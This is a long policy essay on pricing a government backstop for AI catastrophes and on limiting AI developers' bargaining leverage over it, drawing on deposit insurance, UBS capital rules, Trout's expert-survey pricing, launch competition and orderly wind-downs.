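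In October Anthropic presented a draft bill to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. These rules aim to prevent harm and don't settle who pays when it happens. They could make a backstop cheaper by keeping some of the most dangerous models off the market. They would also suit Anthropic if, as it believes, it already takes more care than its rivals.

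The administration has changed its approach to liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks preferred to hold developers liable under existing law rather than write new rules. On October 9 the task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late reports of security incidents. Eastland also reports that it was unsettled whether a developer or its customer would be responsible when a model caused harm. Developers share an interest in making the customer responsible, even if they disagree on other matters.

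About five weeks after that warning, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious incidents more readily. The advice covered action by regulators, and victims could still sue. Eastland's account doesn't mention any developer asking for it. The companies did not have to pay for this relief, but the government may get information it would need to price a backstop.

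Developers' shared requests in 2026 were therefore narrower than a demand for a government backstop. Several wanted an antitrust exemption, and a trade body for large technology firms supported limits on state rules. OpenAI came closest to seeking the kind of protection a backstop gives when it supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic opposed the bill, which suggests that a joint demand would have been difficult.

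Some policy researchers want to make that protection harder to get. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI regulation needs liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". A backstop could be consistent with this if it let the state recover its costs from a careless company, as the swine flu law of 1976 did.

### Telling leverage from other causes

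If a future backstop charged every developer the same fee, that alone would not show that developers had used their leverage. Officials might lack the data to set different fees, which was the case with nuclear plants. They might want a simpler system, which was one reason Congress adopted a flat vaccine tax. Or they might keep fees low to encourage a technology they consider useful.

Administrative ease is a less convincing reason for AI than for vaccines or car insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and suggests the government could assess them itself. Assessing each one separately would be technically hard, but it wouldn't require a large bureaucracy.

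Poor data could explain a flat fee, but would not by itself explain a fee well below the best available estimates. Officials who knew little about the risk would be as likely to charge too much as too little, and cautious ones would add a margin for error.

Other evidence would also help to separate the causes:

| Evidence | Points towards leverage | Points towards another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the law | Officials drop risk-based fees after developers object | The first official draft already has a flat fee |
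| Who gets the best terms | The developers the state could least do without | All developers, or small ones first |
| Better data on losses | The fee stays flat | Officials start to vary the fee |
| The same developers in several countries | The countries that depend on them most charge least | Each country follows its usual practice for insurance |
| Enforcement | Officials waive rules for the largest developers | Officials apply the rules evenly |

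None of these patterns would be enough by itself to show that developers had leverage. Officials might drop a risk-based fee because the developers' objections were correct. A country that depends heavily on AI may also be the most eager to encourage it, so its low fees could reflect either that eagerness or the developers' leverage.

The best test would be a change in the government's fallback, such as a public laboratory or a new supplier becoming able to do much of the frontier developers' work. The premium should then rise at the next renewal if leverage had kept it low, but change little if officials had simply lacked data.

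Structural power is the hardest kind of leverage to detect because officials may soften the terms before a developer asks for anything. The drafts would then show a flat fee from the start, but they would also show one if officials only wanted a simple system. Internal estimates of how much investment strict terms would drive away could help distinguish these explanations, especially if officials had considered a risk-based fee and rejected it to avoid losing investment.

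The task force's advice in November shows how hard it is to identify leverage. Within weeks, the task force went from warning developers to offering them relief. It may have feared harming the industry, or it may have wanted more incident reports and learned that threats discouraged them. If the second explanation is right, agencies should get more reports during the 12 months and have less reason to extend the relief once companies are used to reporting. An extension despite few new reports would be harder to explain without leverage.

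## Fixing prices and conditions before a crisis

Developers can bargain only over terms that are still open. If a government writes the price and conditions of a backstop into law years before a disaster, it avoids the rush that helped the vaccine makers in 1976, and officials have less to concede in private. Governments have tried this with large banks since 1991. Some of the rules have lasted, but the banks have persuaded governments to reopen others.

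### Seven rules that replace negotiation

| Rule | How it works | Leverage it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium formula in statute | The law says what the price depends on and at what rate | Officials can't give one developer a discount | The formula goes out of date, or tracks size because size is easy to measure |
| Independent pricing body | Experts outside the ministry set the price | Access to politicians is worth less | New appointees change course |
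| Minimum price | No premium may fall below a floor | A joint refusal can't push the price to zero | Legislators set the floor too low |
| Surcharge for systemic importance | The developers that are hardest to replace pay more | Being indispensable costs money instead of saving it | Developers rearrange their business to look less important |
| Automatic recoupment | The law requires charges on the industry after a loss | Developers can't bargain over repayment in the middle of a crisis | The company that caused the loss may be bankrupt |
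| Cover as a condition of operating | A developer without cover may not sell its systems | A developer can't hold out by staying uninsured | The state harms its own economy if it enforces the rule |
| Expiry date | The scheme ends unless the legislature renews it | Lenient terms don't continue by default | Renewal comes when the state depends on developers even more |

Officials can't easily adjust a pricing formula for one company, but a legislature may take years to correct it. A pricing body can update its estimates every year, though developers will try to influence every judgement it is free to make. Legislators can combine the two by specifying in law what the price must depend on and leaving the body to measure it. American deposit insurance works roughly this way. Congress sets a minimum target for the insurance fund, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks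 premiums that vary with their risk.

The history of the FDIC's deposit insurance fund is a good argument for setting a minimum price for a backstop. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks while the fund was above its target, and for the next ten years most banks paid nothing for their insurance. At the end of 2009, after the financial crisis, the fund had a deficit of almost $21 billion. The government would be even more prone to undercharge for an AI backstop, because it might go decades without a loss and its premiums would look too high all that time.

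Making cover compulsory leaves a developer worse off without a deal, but it can also strengthen developers that bargain together. In the earlier bargaining example, developers that would carry on uninsured gained nothing by doing so, because the state lost nothing if the talks failed. If the law closes every uninsured developer, the state also loses their services when talks fail, so a joint refusal becomes a serious threat again. Legislators can avoid this by making the premium a legal obligation with no terms to negotiate. A developer that sells its systems would owe the premium set by the formula, as an employer owes payroll tax.

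### A surcharge for being hard to replace

After 2008, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to be able to absorb more of their own losses. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, scores each large bank on five equally weighted measures: size, ties to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and takes losses before ordinary lenders do.

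The international surcharge runs from 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The United States adopted a stricter version in 2015, with surcharges of up to 4.5 percent for its eight most important banks. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 4 percent surcharge needs an extra $40 billion from its shareholders.

The bank keeps this money, so the surcharge works more like a larger first loss under a backstop than like a premium. Being hard to replace still gives a bank a strong bargaining position in a crisis, but it also subjects the bank to the surcharge every year beforehand. An AI version could be based on a developer's share of critical services and the time its customers would need to switch.

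Some banks have lowered their systemic importance scores by shrinking parts of their business at the end of the year, when regulators took the measurements. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer might lower its score by selling its models through cloud companies, so that fewer customers appeared to be its own.

### The least-cost rule and its exception

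Another rule limits what officials can give away once a bank has failed. During the 1980s, American regulators often protected all of a failed bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit. In 1991 Congress required the FDIC to handle each failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so large depositors often lose money.

The law allows an exception when following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The exception requires approval from two thirds of the FDIC's board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. The Government Accountability Office then reviews the decision, and the FDIC must recover the loss from the banking industry. Officials first invoked the exception in 2008. In 2010 Congress restricted it to banks that have already failed, so officials can no longer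 use it to keep a struggling bank open.

In March 2023 all the required officials agreed within a weekend to use the systemic risk exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Requiring several bodies to agree gave little protection when they all feared the same panic. But the law already required banks to repay the cost, so nobody had to negotiate repayment while depositors were fleeing.

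Congress had let the FDIC decide which banks would pay, taking into account who had benefited. The FDIC based the special charge on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion at the end of 2022. The rate came to about 0.27 percent over two years. A bank with $6 billion of uninsured deposits therefore owed $2.7 million. A bank with $1 trillion had 167 times the uninsured deposits but owed about $2.7 billion, almost a thousand times as much.

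When the FDIC approved the charge in November 2023, it expected to collect $16.3 billion from 114 banking groups. Groups with more than $50 billion in assets would pay over 95 percent of it, and groups with less than $5 billion would pay nothing. JP Morgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup together booked about $8.6 billion in charges, more than half the total.

A government can therefore make the largest companies in an industry pay most of the cost of a rescue. But the FDIC had a political advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because thousands of small banks wanted the large ones to pay, and there is no similarly large group of small frontier developers.

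The charge also did little to reward careful banks. Silicon Valley Bank had taken the risk, but its surviving competitors paid, each according to its deposits rather than how well it had managed its own risks. Recouping losses this way protects taxpayers, but it can't replace a risk-based premium.

A requirement that the government recover its payments may also not cover the largest losses. The American terrorism insurance programme requires the Treasury to recover 140 percent of its payments up to an industry-wide threshold, but recovery beyond that is optional. In an AI catastrophe, most of the government's payments might be above the threshold.

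### The American capital rules since 2023

Banks have had more success opposing ordinary capital requirements. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by about 19 percent. The banks argued that loans would become more expensive, and their trade groups ran television advertisements against the proposal and prepared to sue. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, outlined a weaker version with a 9 percent increase for those banks, but the regulators never issued it. In March 2026, under new leadership, they proposed a package that included changes to the surcharge and would slightly lower the largest banks' requirements.

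Lobbying and a presidential election both contributed to this reversal, though it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The reversal was easier because the figures were in regulations, which agency boards can rewrite, whereas the least-cost rule is a statute that only Congress can change.

Large banks have had mixed success in shaping regulation since 2008. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, describe how European banks failed to stop a cap on bonuses, while a coalition of the largest banks and national authorities blocked a plan to restructure those banks. American banks had to accept a ban on trading with their own money purely for profit, but their lobbying kept limits on pay weak. Some research also finds that the terms of the large fines banks paid were much less punitive than the headline amounts suggested. A developer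 might similarly accept a high published premium and focus its bargaining on how the government measures risk.

### UBS and the threat to leave Switzerland

UBS has contested its capital rules since it took over Credit Suisse in 2023, and it can threaten to leave Switzerland more credibly than most banks could threaten to leave their home countries. Its balance sheet is about twice the size of the Swiss economy, and much of its business is abroad.

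The Swiss government and UBS disagree about how the bank should finance its foreign subsidiaries. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) explains that a Swiss parent bank can finance around half the value of its foreign subsidiaries with debt. Any loss in a subsidiary's value then lowers the parent's own capital ratio. Credit Suisse's subsidiaries were a large part of the reason it could not recover without help. The government therefore wants the full value of foreign subsidiaries backed by shareholders' money, known as Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital. UBS would prefer to use some Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which are cheaper for the bank and whose holders can lose everything in a crisis, as Credit Suisse's did.

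UBS first gained time. The government had planned to impose the change by administrative order, which could have raised the bank's requirement by $25 billion as early as 2026. Bloomberg's *Swiss Move to Slow Down Changes to UBS Capital Requirements* reports that it decided to ask parliament instead, delaying the rules until 2028 or later. The lower house voted 104 to 86 against delaying a smaller measure, worth about $3 billion, on software and tax assets, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Lawmakers Vote to Move Ahead on Bank Capital Revamp*. But the government softened that measure in April 2026, after most of the groups it consulted had opposed it.

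The government also made threats. It offered UBS seven years to comply with the main rule, but only if parliament did not delay the bill. It also warned that it might bring back the stricter treatment of tax assets by order if parliament weakened the bill too much. Parliament could override such an order, but this might take years (Business Day, 2026).

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that UBS might move its headquarters abroad. *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in September the bank discussed doing so through a merger with a foreign bank. UBS has not publicly confirmed these plans. On September 30, Artisan Partners, a UBS investor, urged the board to move the bank abroad and said the rules could cost shareholders $36 billion in market value. UBS (2026) argues that full backing would "over-insure" against an unrealistic scenario.

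| Version | Backing for foreign subsidiaries | Extra capital for UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules, according to UBS | 45% CET1 and 17% AT1 | None |
| Government bill, April 2026 | 100% CET1 | About $20 billion (government estimate) |
| Committee compromise, 2026 | 50% CET1 and up to 50% AT1 | About $13 billion, which could all be AT1 (UBS estimate) |
| Upper house, September 2026 | 90% CET1 | About $16 billion (UBS estimate) |

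The figures for the compromise come from WealthBriefing (2026). Two days before the upper house voted, UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called using AT1 bonds for part of the requirement "bearable" (Swissinfo, *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote*, 2026). The upper house chose a stricter version. It rejected full backing by 23 to 22, then passed 90 percent by 29 to 16, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026).

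On November 24 a lower-house committee also chose 90 percent, by 13 votes to 12, with a large minority preferring 80 percent. Colliander reports that the committee asked the government to examine a different way of valuing the subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs. The full lower house was due to vote in December, and the bill would return to the upper house if the two disagreed. Reuters had reported the week before the committee's vote that UBS was about to give up the fight.

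On UBS's figures, each percentage point of CET1 backing costs about $0.36 billion, so the step down from 100 to 90 percent is worth about $3.6 billion, less than a fifth of the increase the government wanted. UBS gained more from the delay than from this reduction. It might have won some of these concessions without any threat, because business groups, several cantons and two political parties also opposed the government's plan.

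UBS's threat to leave may have achieved so little because its departure would also relieve Switzerland of a risk. The country would lose jobs and taxes, but it would no longer have to rescue a bank twice the size of its economy if it failed. Another government would have to take on that risk and might want strict rules too. An AI developer's departure would reduce a country's risk less, because an AI accident abroad could still harm its people.

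### The price of the Swiss liquidity backstop

Switzerland is also arguing about the price of a public liquidity backstop, and this price resembles an AI backstop premium more closely. Under the backstop, the central bank lends to a bank that is solvent but running out of cash because customers are withdrawing their money, and the state guarantees the loan. No law provided for this when Credit Suisse needed it, so the government had to use an emergency ordinance (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, 2024).

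The Swiss government sent parliament a bill for a permanent backstop in September 2023. It included a yearly fee that banks would pay whether or not they ever used the backstop. The government had added the fee after consulting on an earlier draft, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council adopts dispatch on introduction of a public liquidity backstop*. Some of the support for the fee came from smaller banks. The financial news site finews.ch reports that the head of the regional banks' association feared the backstop would give large rivals an extra line of defence that small banks lacked.

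The proposed formula takes a bank's total exposure and subtracts its main capital, its easily sold assets and the assets it has set aside as collateral for central bank loans. Every bank would pay the same rate on the remainder, between 0.005 and 0.015 percent a year. A bank with 1,000 billion francs of exposure and 400 billion of deductions would pay between 30 and 90 million francs a year. Holding another 100 billion in easily sold assets would cut its fee by 5 to 15 million. The fee rises with risk, but by too little to change how a bank behaves.

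*Pricing liquidity support* (Isch-Taudien, Monnet and Niepelt, 2026) compares the fee with the value of the expected rescue. All the covered banks together would have paid 70 to 210 million francs in 2022. On cautious assumptions, the expectation of state support saved UBS alone at least $2.9 billion in borrowing costs that year, more than ten times the highest total fee. The liquidity backstop would be only one part of that support, so its fee need not match the full saving, but it still looks low. Under the proposal, the fee must be bearable in relation to a bank's profits, so a financially weak bank could argue for paying less.

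The capital rules could recover more. UBS puts the annual cost of all the extra capital it needs because of the Credit Suisse takeover at about $2.5 billion, close to the estimated saving.

Politicians have linked the disputes over capital and the fee, so fixing one term can move the bargaining to another. Hannes Germann, a member of the upper-house committee responsible for the bill, told Reuters that banks with enough capital should not have to pay the fee as well (Luthi). The Swiss Bankers Association opposes any advance fee, arguing that large banks already bear the cost of their protection and would pay substantial interest and premiums if they used the backstop.

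On October 13, 2026, the committee supported the backstop but voted 7 to 5 to charge the fee only to UBS, according to La Télé's *Backstop de liquidité public soutenu en commission, UBS traitée à part* (2026). The other three systemically important banks would get the same protection for free. The committee reasoned that foreign business is much riskier than Swiss business. Charging only UBS departs from a flat price, but it is also a concession to the other three banks, whose risk is small but not zero. AI developers could split in the same way if the safer ones persuaded legislators to charge only the most exposed company.

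### Trout's survey of experts

Regulators can base prices in banking on decades of failures, but for AI they would have to rely on judgement. Developers know the most about their own systems, and Trout's 2024 proposal is meant to obtain that knowledge without letting them set their own price.

A government agency would first estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Every year it would ask experts questions such as how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster. Developers would have to take part to train a frontier model that year. The answers would determine what developers pay for each training run, under a fee schedule fixed until the next survey. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

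Nobody can check an expert's estimate against a disaster that has not happened, so Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The rule rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. An honest answer therefore has the best chance of being surprisingly common, as long as most other people are honest too.

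Suppose 20 people, five of them from developers, must say whether a model has a 0.2 percent or a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If everyone is honest, 12 choose 1 percent, including all five developers, and 8 choose 0.2 percent. Everyone predicted that 45 percent of people would choose the higher figure, but 60 percent did. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

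- 1 percent scores ln(0.60 / 0.45) = 0.29
- 0.2 percent scores ln(0.40 / 0.55) = −0.32

A second part of the score, which rewards accurate predictions, makes little difference here. If the fee is the average estimate multiplied by $100 billion, each developer pays $680 million per training run.

### When developers coordinate their answers

Now suppose that the agency pays $100 million per point, and that developers who believe the risk is 1 percent answer 0.2 percent instead.

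| Developers who lie | Fee per training run | Score of a developer who lies | Result of lying for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $680 million | | |
| One | $640 million | −0.20 | Loses $9 million |
| All five | $480 million | 0.17 | Gains $188 million |

A developer that lies alone saves $40 million on its fee but loses $49 million from its score. When all five lie, they save $200 million each and lose only $12 million. Their lie makes 0.2 percent the surprisingly common answer, so the rule rewards it. The seven honest experts who still answer 1 percent lose 0.25 points each.

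Trout acknowledges that the survey is vulnerable to collusion and suggests several repairs. One is to leave a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee. A developer acting alone then can't lower its fee by lying, but it can raise its competitors' fees by answering honestly. Trout expects this temptation to break up any agreement to lie, but in the example it might not. If four developers lie and the fifth tells the truth, the fifth pays the same fee as if it had lied, but loses $28 million from its score because the scoring still rewards the lie more. It would break the agreement only if raising each rival's fee by about $42 million were worth that $28 million to it.

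Adding independent experts works better. Among 100 people with the same split of honest answers, five lying developers would have no more effect than one liar among 20, and each would lose money. But it would be hard to find 95 people who know frontier AI well and don't depend on the developers for a job or a grant. Their payments would also have to be much smaller than the developers', because at $100 million a point an honest expert with the less popular view would lose $32 million.

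Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and forbid developers from running their own surveys of experts just beforehand. Such a survey would reveal how people were going to answer, so no honest answer could then be surprisingly common. The agency could keep individual answers secret so that cartel members could not check whether the others had kept their word. A minimum price of $600 million would reduce what each developer saves through the joint lie from $200 million to $80 million.

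Even if respondents answer honestly, a survey that asks only about models of a certain size would have two developers that use the same computing power pay the same fee, even if one is more careful than the other. Trout criticises nuclear indemnity fees for the same fault. The agency could ask about each developer by name, but each developer's competitors would then have a reason to exaggerate its risks.

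Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that developers help to choose. Projects that several developers support would get more public money. Under the usual formula, a developer that gave $5 million to a project alone would get no public money for it, but if five developers gave $1 million each, the state would add $20 million. This encourages research that benefits everyone, but it also returns part of the fees to the developers that paid them. Developers could increase that return by agreeing to support one another's projects.

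### Expiry dates

Trout's scheme would either expire or return risk to companies over time, and the American terrorism programme has done some of both. Congress created it in 2002 for three years and has renewed it four times, most recently until the end of 2027. Congress let it lapse once, for 12 days. Over those renewals, the government's share of losses above each insurer's deductible fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the smallest total loss that triggers the programme rose from $5 million to $200 million.

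Expiry dates therefore gave Congress regular chances to tighten the terms, although they never ended the programme. Similar dates in an AI backstop would help the developers if public services had come to rely on those developers by then, because the government would fear a lapse as much as the companies did.

Backstop terms that become stricter unless the legislature votes otherwise would be better than terms that expire. For example, the law could raise the amount of losses that developers must cover before the government pays by a tenth every two years. Developers would have to win a public vote in the legislature to stop the increase, whereas with an ordinary expiry date they can use the threat of a lapse to demand a quick renewal.

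### When a rule binds a later legislature

A later legislature can repeal a premium formula, but some rules are harder to change than others. In Switzerland, 50,000 voters can force a referendum on a new law, and the Social Democrats have hinted that they may seek one if parliament weakens the UBS bill. A rule also lasts longer when someone would lose from its repeal, as small banks would if Congress exempted large banks from special charges.

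Contracts bind a government more tightly than laws do, but they tend to protect the company. In the 1980s, American regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. If officials put lenient terms for an AI backstop into long contracts, a later Congress could find them expensive to correct. Short contracts, or a clause letting the government change the price, would reduce that risk.

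The events of 2023 suggest that officials will follow a rule set in advance if doing so after a disaster would not make the disaster worse. They used the exception to the least-cost rule in March 2023 because following the rule might have spread the panic, but they collected the special charge the next year because doing so put no bank in danger. Rules that require premiums in quiet years and repayments spread over several years therefore have a good chance of being followed. If hospitals and banks were relying on a developer's systems, officials would be much less likely to enforce a rule that shut it down for breaking its safety conditions.

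## Making developers replaceable and refusal affordable

If hospitals and banks had another AI system ready to use, officials would find it easier to shut down a developer that broke its safety conditions, and they would have less to fear from developers jointly refusing a backstop. A government can prepare substitutes, keep a failed developer's services running, give developers reasons to police one another, or look for a price for the backstop that neither side controls. All of these measures cost money, and some could give developers new leverage.

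### What a second supplier did to the price of rocket launches

In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which had competed to launch American military satellites, merged their rocket businesses into a joint venture called United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon supported the merger because it wanted to keep both companies' rockets flying and doubted there was enough work for two competitors. For most of the next decade, ULA had almost no competition for its most important launches.

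SpaceX won the Air Force's approval to compete in May 2015. In April 2016 it won a contract to launch a GPS navigation satellite for $82.7 million. The general in charge of buying launches said this was 40 percent less than ULA had been charging, which implies ULA's price was about $138 million. ULA hadn't bid for the contract, but in 2017 its chief executive said it had cut the cost of its Atlas rocket by more than a third.

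Competition doesn't explain all of that saving, since SpaceX also built its rockets more cheaply. A second AI developer with the same costs as the first would probably save a government less.

The government had also helped create its second supplier. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the space station, when the company had reached orbit only once. If a government waits for a second AI developer to qualify for secret work without help, it may wait a long time, since Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months.

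The government has to keep buying from the second supplier for it to stay in business. The military later divided a batch of launches in advance, giving about 60 percent to the winner and 40 percent to the runner-up. If the runner-up charges 20 percent more than the winner, the total bill rises by 8 percent, which is a modest price for being able to refuse one supplier's demands.

But two contracts don't guarantee two working suppliers. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts, but Boeing's capsule had serious problems, and by June 2025 only SpaceX's Dragon was in regular American use. That month President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, then took it back within hours.

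A second supplier is also little help if both refuse to cooperate. For that, the government needs a substitute from outside the group.

### Moving to another model

Customers can use a second supplier only if they can move their work to it. According to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's financial regulators, British financial firms use outside suppliers' AI in 53 percent of their high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). These are roughly the systems whose failure would matter most to the firm or its customers.

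Some companies already spread ordinary computing between suppliers. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Spreading AI work between developers is harder, because their models may answer the same question differently, whereas two cloud providers can run identical software.

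British rules require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the maximum tolerable disruption to it. A limit measured only in hours of downtime would miss a model that keeps answering but becomes less accurate, so Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat the service as having failed.

The same standard would also help a government test a replacement. It could require its contractors to run a sample of real work through a second developer's model every few months and compare the decisions. If the sample were 5 percent of the work, the contractor's bill for using models would rise by about 5 percent, plus the cost of checking the answers.

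Rivals also need enough computing power to take on new customers. Suppose a developer with 40 percent of the market withdraws, and its customers divide equally between two rivals with 30 percent each. Each rival would then need two thirds more capacity, which neither is likely to have spare.

### Public computing capacity

A government could own some of the spare capacity. Britain's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. xAI had around 200,000 chips at one site in 2025, about 37 times as many. Few governments will pay for enough chips to match the frontier developers at training new models.

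Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. If the leading developers withdrew, the government could run open-weight models on publicly owned computers for the services that matter most, such as hospital records or benefit payments. It would then lose less from a joint refusal, although these services would lose some quality and officials could not replace the most advanced defence systems this way.

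The chips lose much of their value within a few years, so buying them only for emergencies would be wasteful. Researchers could use them in normal times if they agreed to hand them over to essential services in a crisis. Renting reserved capacity from cloud companies would be cheaper, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft might be among the companies the government is negotiating with.

### Keeping the service and letting the owners lose

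The collapse of the British energy supplier Bulb in November 2021 was a useful test of orderly failure. When smaller suppliers failed that autumn, the regulator moved their customers to rivals, but Bulb had more than 1.5 million customers and was too large for that. A court appointed special administrators, who were legally required to keep supplying energy as well as deal with Bulb's debts. They ran the company with public loans until a competitor, Octopus, took over its customers in December 2022, and Bulb's shareholders lost their investment.

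The special administration put a large amount of public money at risk. Official forecasters at one point expected it to cost £6.5 billion, but energy prices then fell and Octopus repaid roughly £3 billion of public support.

American bankruptcy law could do part of this for an AI developer by letting it keep operating while a court holds off its creditors. But the developer would have to find new money to pay its bills, and the court would mainly protect the creditors rather than hospitals that depend on the product. A special regime would need to preserve several things that a bankrupt developer could lose quickly.

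| What has to survive | How the developer could lose it | What a wind-down plan could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Thieves copy them, or an unsuitable buyer acquires them | A secure copy with a trustee, and official approval of any sale |
| Computing contracts | A cloud company stops service over unpaid bills | Several months of prepaid capacity that an administrator can take over |
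| Security and safety staff | Rivals hire them | Money set aside to pay them to stay |
| Filters and monitoring around the model | Nobody left knows how to run them | Written instructions and a yearly rehearsal |
| Customers' data and settings | Customers can't retrieve them | Regular exports in a format other systems can read |

An administrator would need security staff as well as the weights. Without that staff, nobody would be protecting a valuable and possibly dangerous system. The trustee's copy would also give thieves a second target.

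The plan needs its own funding. If a developer's essential services cost $500 million a month to run, keeping them going for six months, about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude, would take $3 billion. The developer could pay in advance into a reserve that its other creditors couldn't reach.

A wind-down plan would work best for a developer that had simply run out of money. If its model had just caused a catastrophe, officials might want to switch that model off immediately. The plan should therefore include an older version or a rival's model that the administrator could use instead.

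### Britain's rules for critical third parties

Once the Treasury has designated a supplier as a critical third party, British regulators oversee those of its services that matter to the whole financial system, as the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains. The FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8* requires these suppliers to prepare for any such service ending "for any reason". Their preparations must include arrangements to close the service in an orderly way, transfer it to someone else where applicable, and return customers' assets.

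The words "for any reason" matter for bargaining because they cover a supplier that chooses to leave as well as one that goes bankrupt. A designated AI developer that threatened to withdraw would already have had to plan for its own replacement. But the rule mainly concerns an orderly exit. A bank would recover its own data but presumably not the developer's model, and the rule would not require anyone to keep the service running for months, the way Bulb's administrators did.

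The first designations, in July 2026, covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight lists the five added in November as BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Regulators might reach some AI services through the cloud companies, but only if they count those AI services as systemic. The Treasury expects the list to stay short.

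The regime also covers only finance, so hospitals and power companies would need a similar one. The regulators' guidance, the Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024), describes its purpose as managing risks to the financial system. Britain may get wider powers by another route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government amendment that would let officials inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the current approach, including liability for harm and a power to stop dangerous systems.

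Even a designated developer might not fear the regulators' strongest penalty, which is to stop it from serving financial firms. If banks could not replace the developer, the penalty would hurt them too, so the regulators need working substitutes before they can make a credible threat.

### Paying victims directly

A government that can compensate victims itself has less reason to rescue the company that harmed them. What happens to the company's debt when the government pays matters greatly.

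The American response to September 11 is a poor model. Eleven days after the attacks, the president signed a law creating a fund that eventually paid victims and their families about $7 billion. The same law gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance coverage. People who accepted money from the fund generally gave up their right to sue the airlines. The airlines deserved much more sympathy than a careless AI developer would, but the law shows how easily help for victims can become help for a company.

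For AI, the fund could instead take over each victim's claim when it pays. The developer would then owe the fund what it had owed the victims. If the developer were bankrupt, the fund's recovery would depend on its place among the creditors. Suppose the fund has paid victims $10 billion, the developer also owes lenders $6 billion, and $4 billion of assets remain. The fund gets $2.5 billion if all creditors rank equally, and all $4 billion if it ranks first.

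Putting the fund first would also make lenders more careful, because an accident could wipe out their loans even if taxpayers helped the victims. Developers would pay more to borrow, and lenders would try to protect themselves by taking chips or buildings as collateral. Congress would therefore have to settle the ranking before lenders made the loans.

A fund that can't recover what it pays out is likely to encourage carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds financed mainly by a fixed industry tax, such as the American one for oil spills. It considers these funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A fund also needs people who can handle claims quickly. Under the nuclear scheme, private insurers keep staff ready to pay emergency relief, and an AI fund could hire insurers to do the same without making them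 bear the losses.

### Making competitors pay

The law could require other AI developers, rather than taxpayers, to cover the damages that a developer can't pay after causing a catastrophe. Friedman (2025) proposes this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

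For example, suppose a developer causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. If three competitors cover the remaining $30 billion in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, they pay $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. If the chance of this disaster is 1 percent a year, the largest competitor's expected cost is $150 million a year. Halving the chance would save it $75 million a year, which would pay for a lot of safety research and inspections.

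Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, auditing one another or forming an insurer together. The nuclear industry's record is less encouraging. In 1975, Congress made nuclear operators liable for one another's accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that operators did not create an effective self-regulator until after Three Mile Island, four years later. They would have to pay only after an accident, and the prospect of a distant payment may not be enough to change behaviour.

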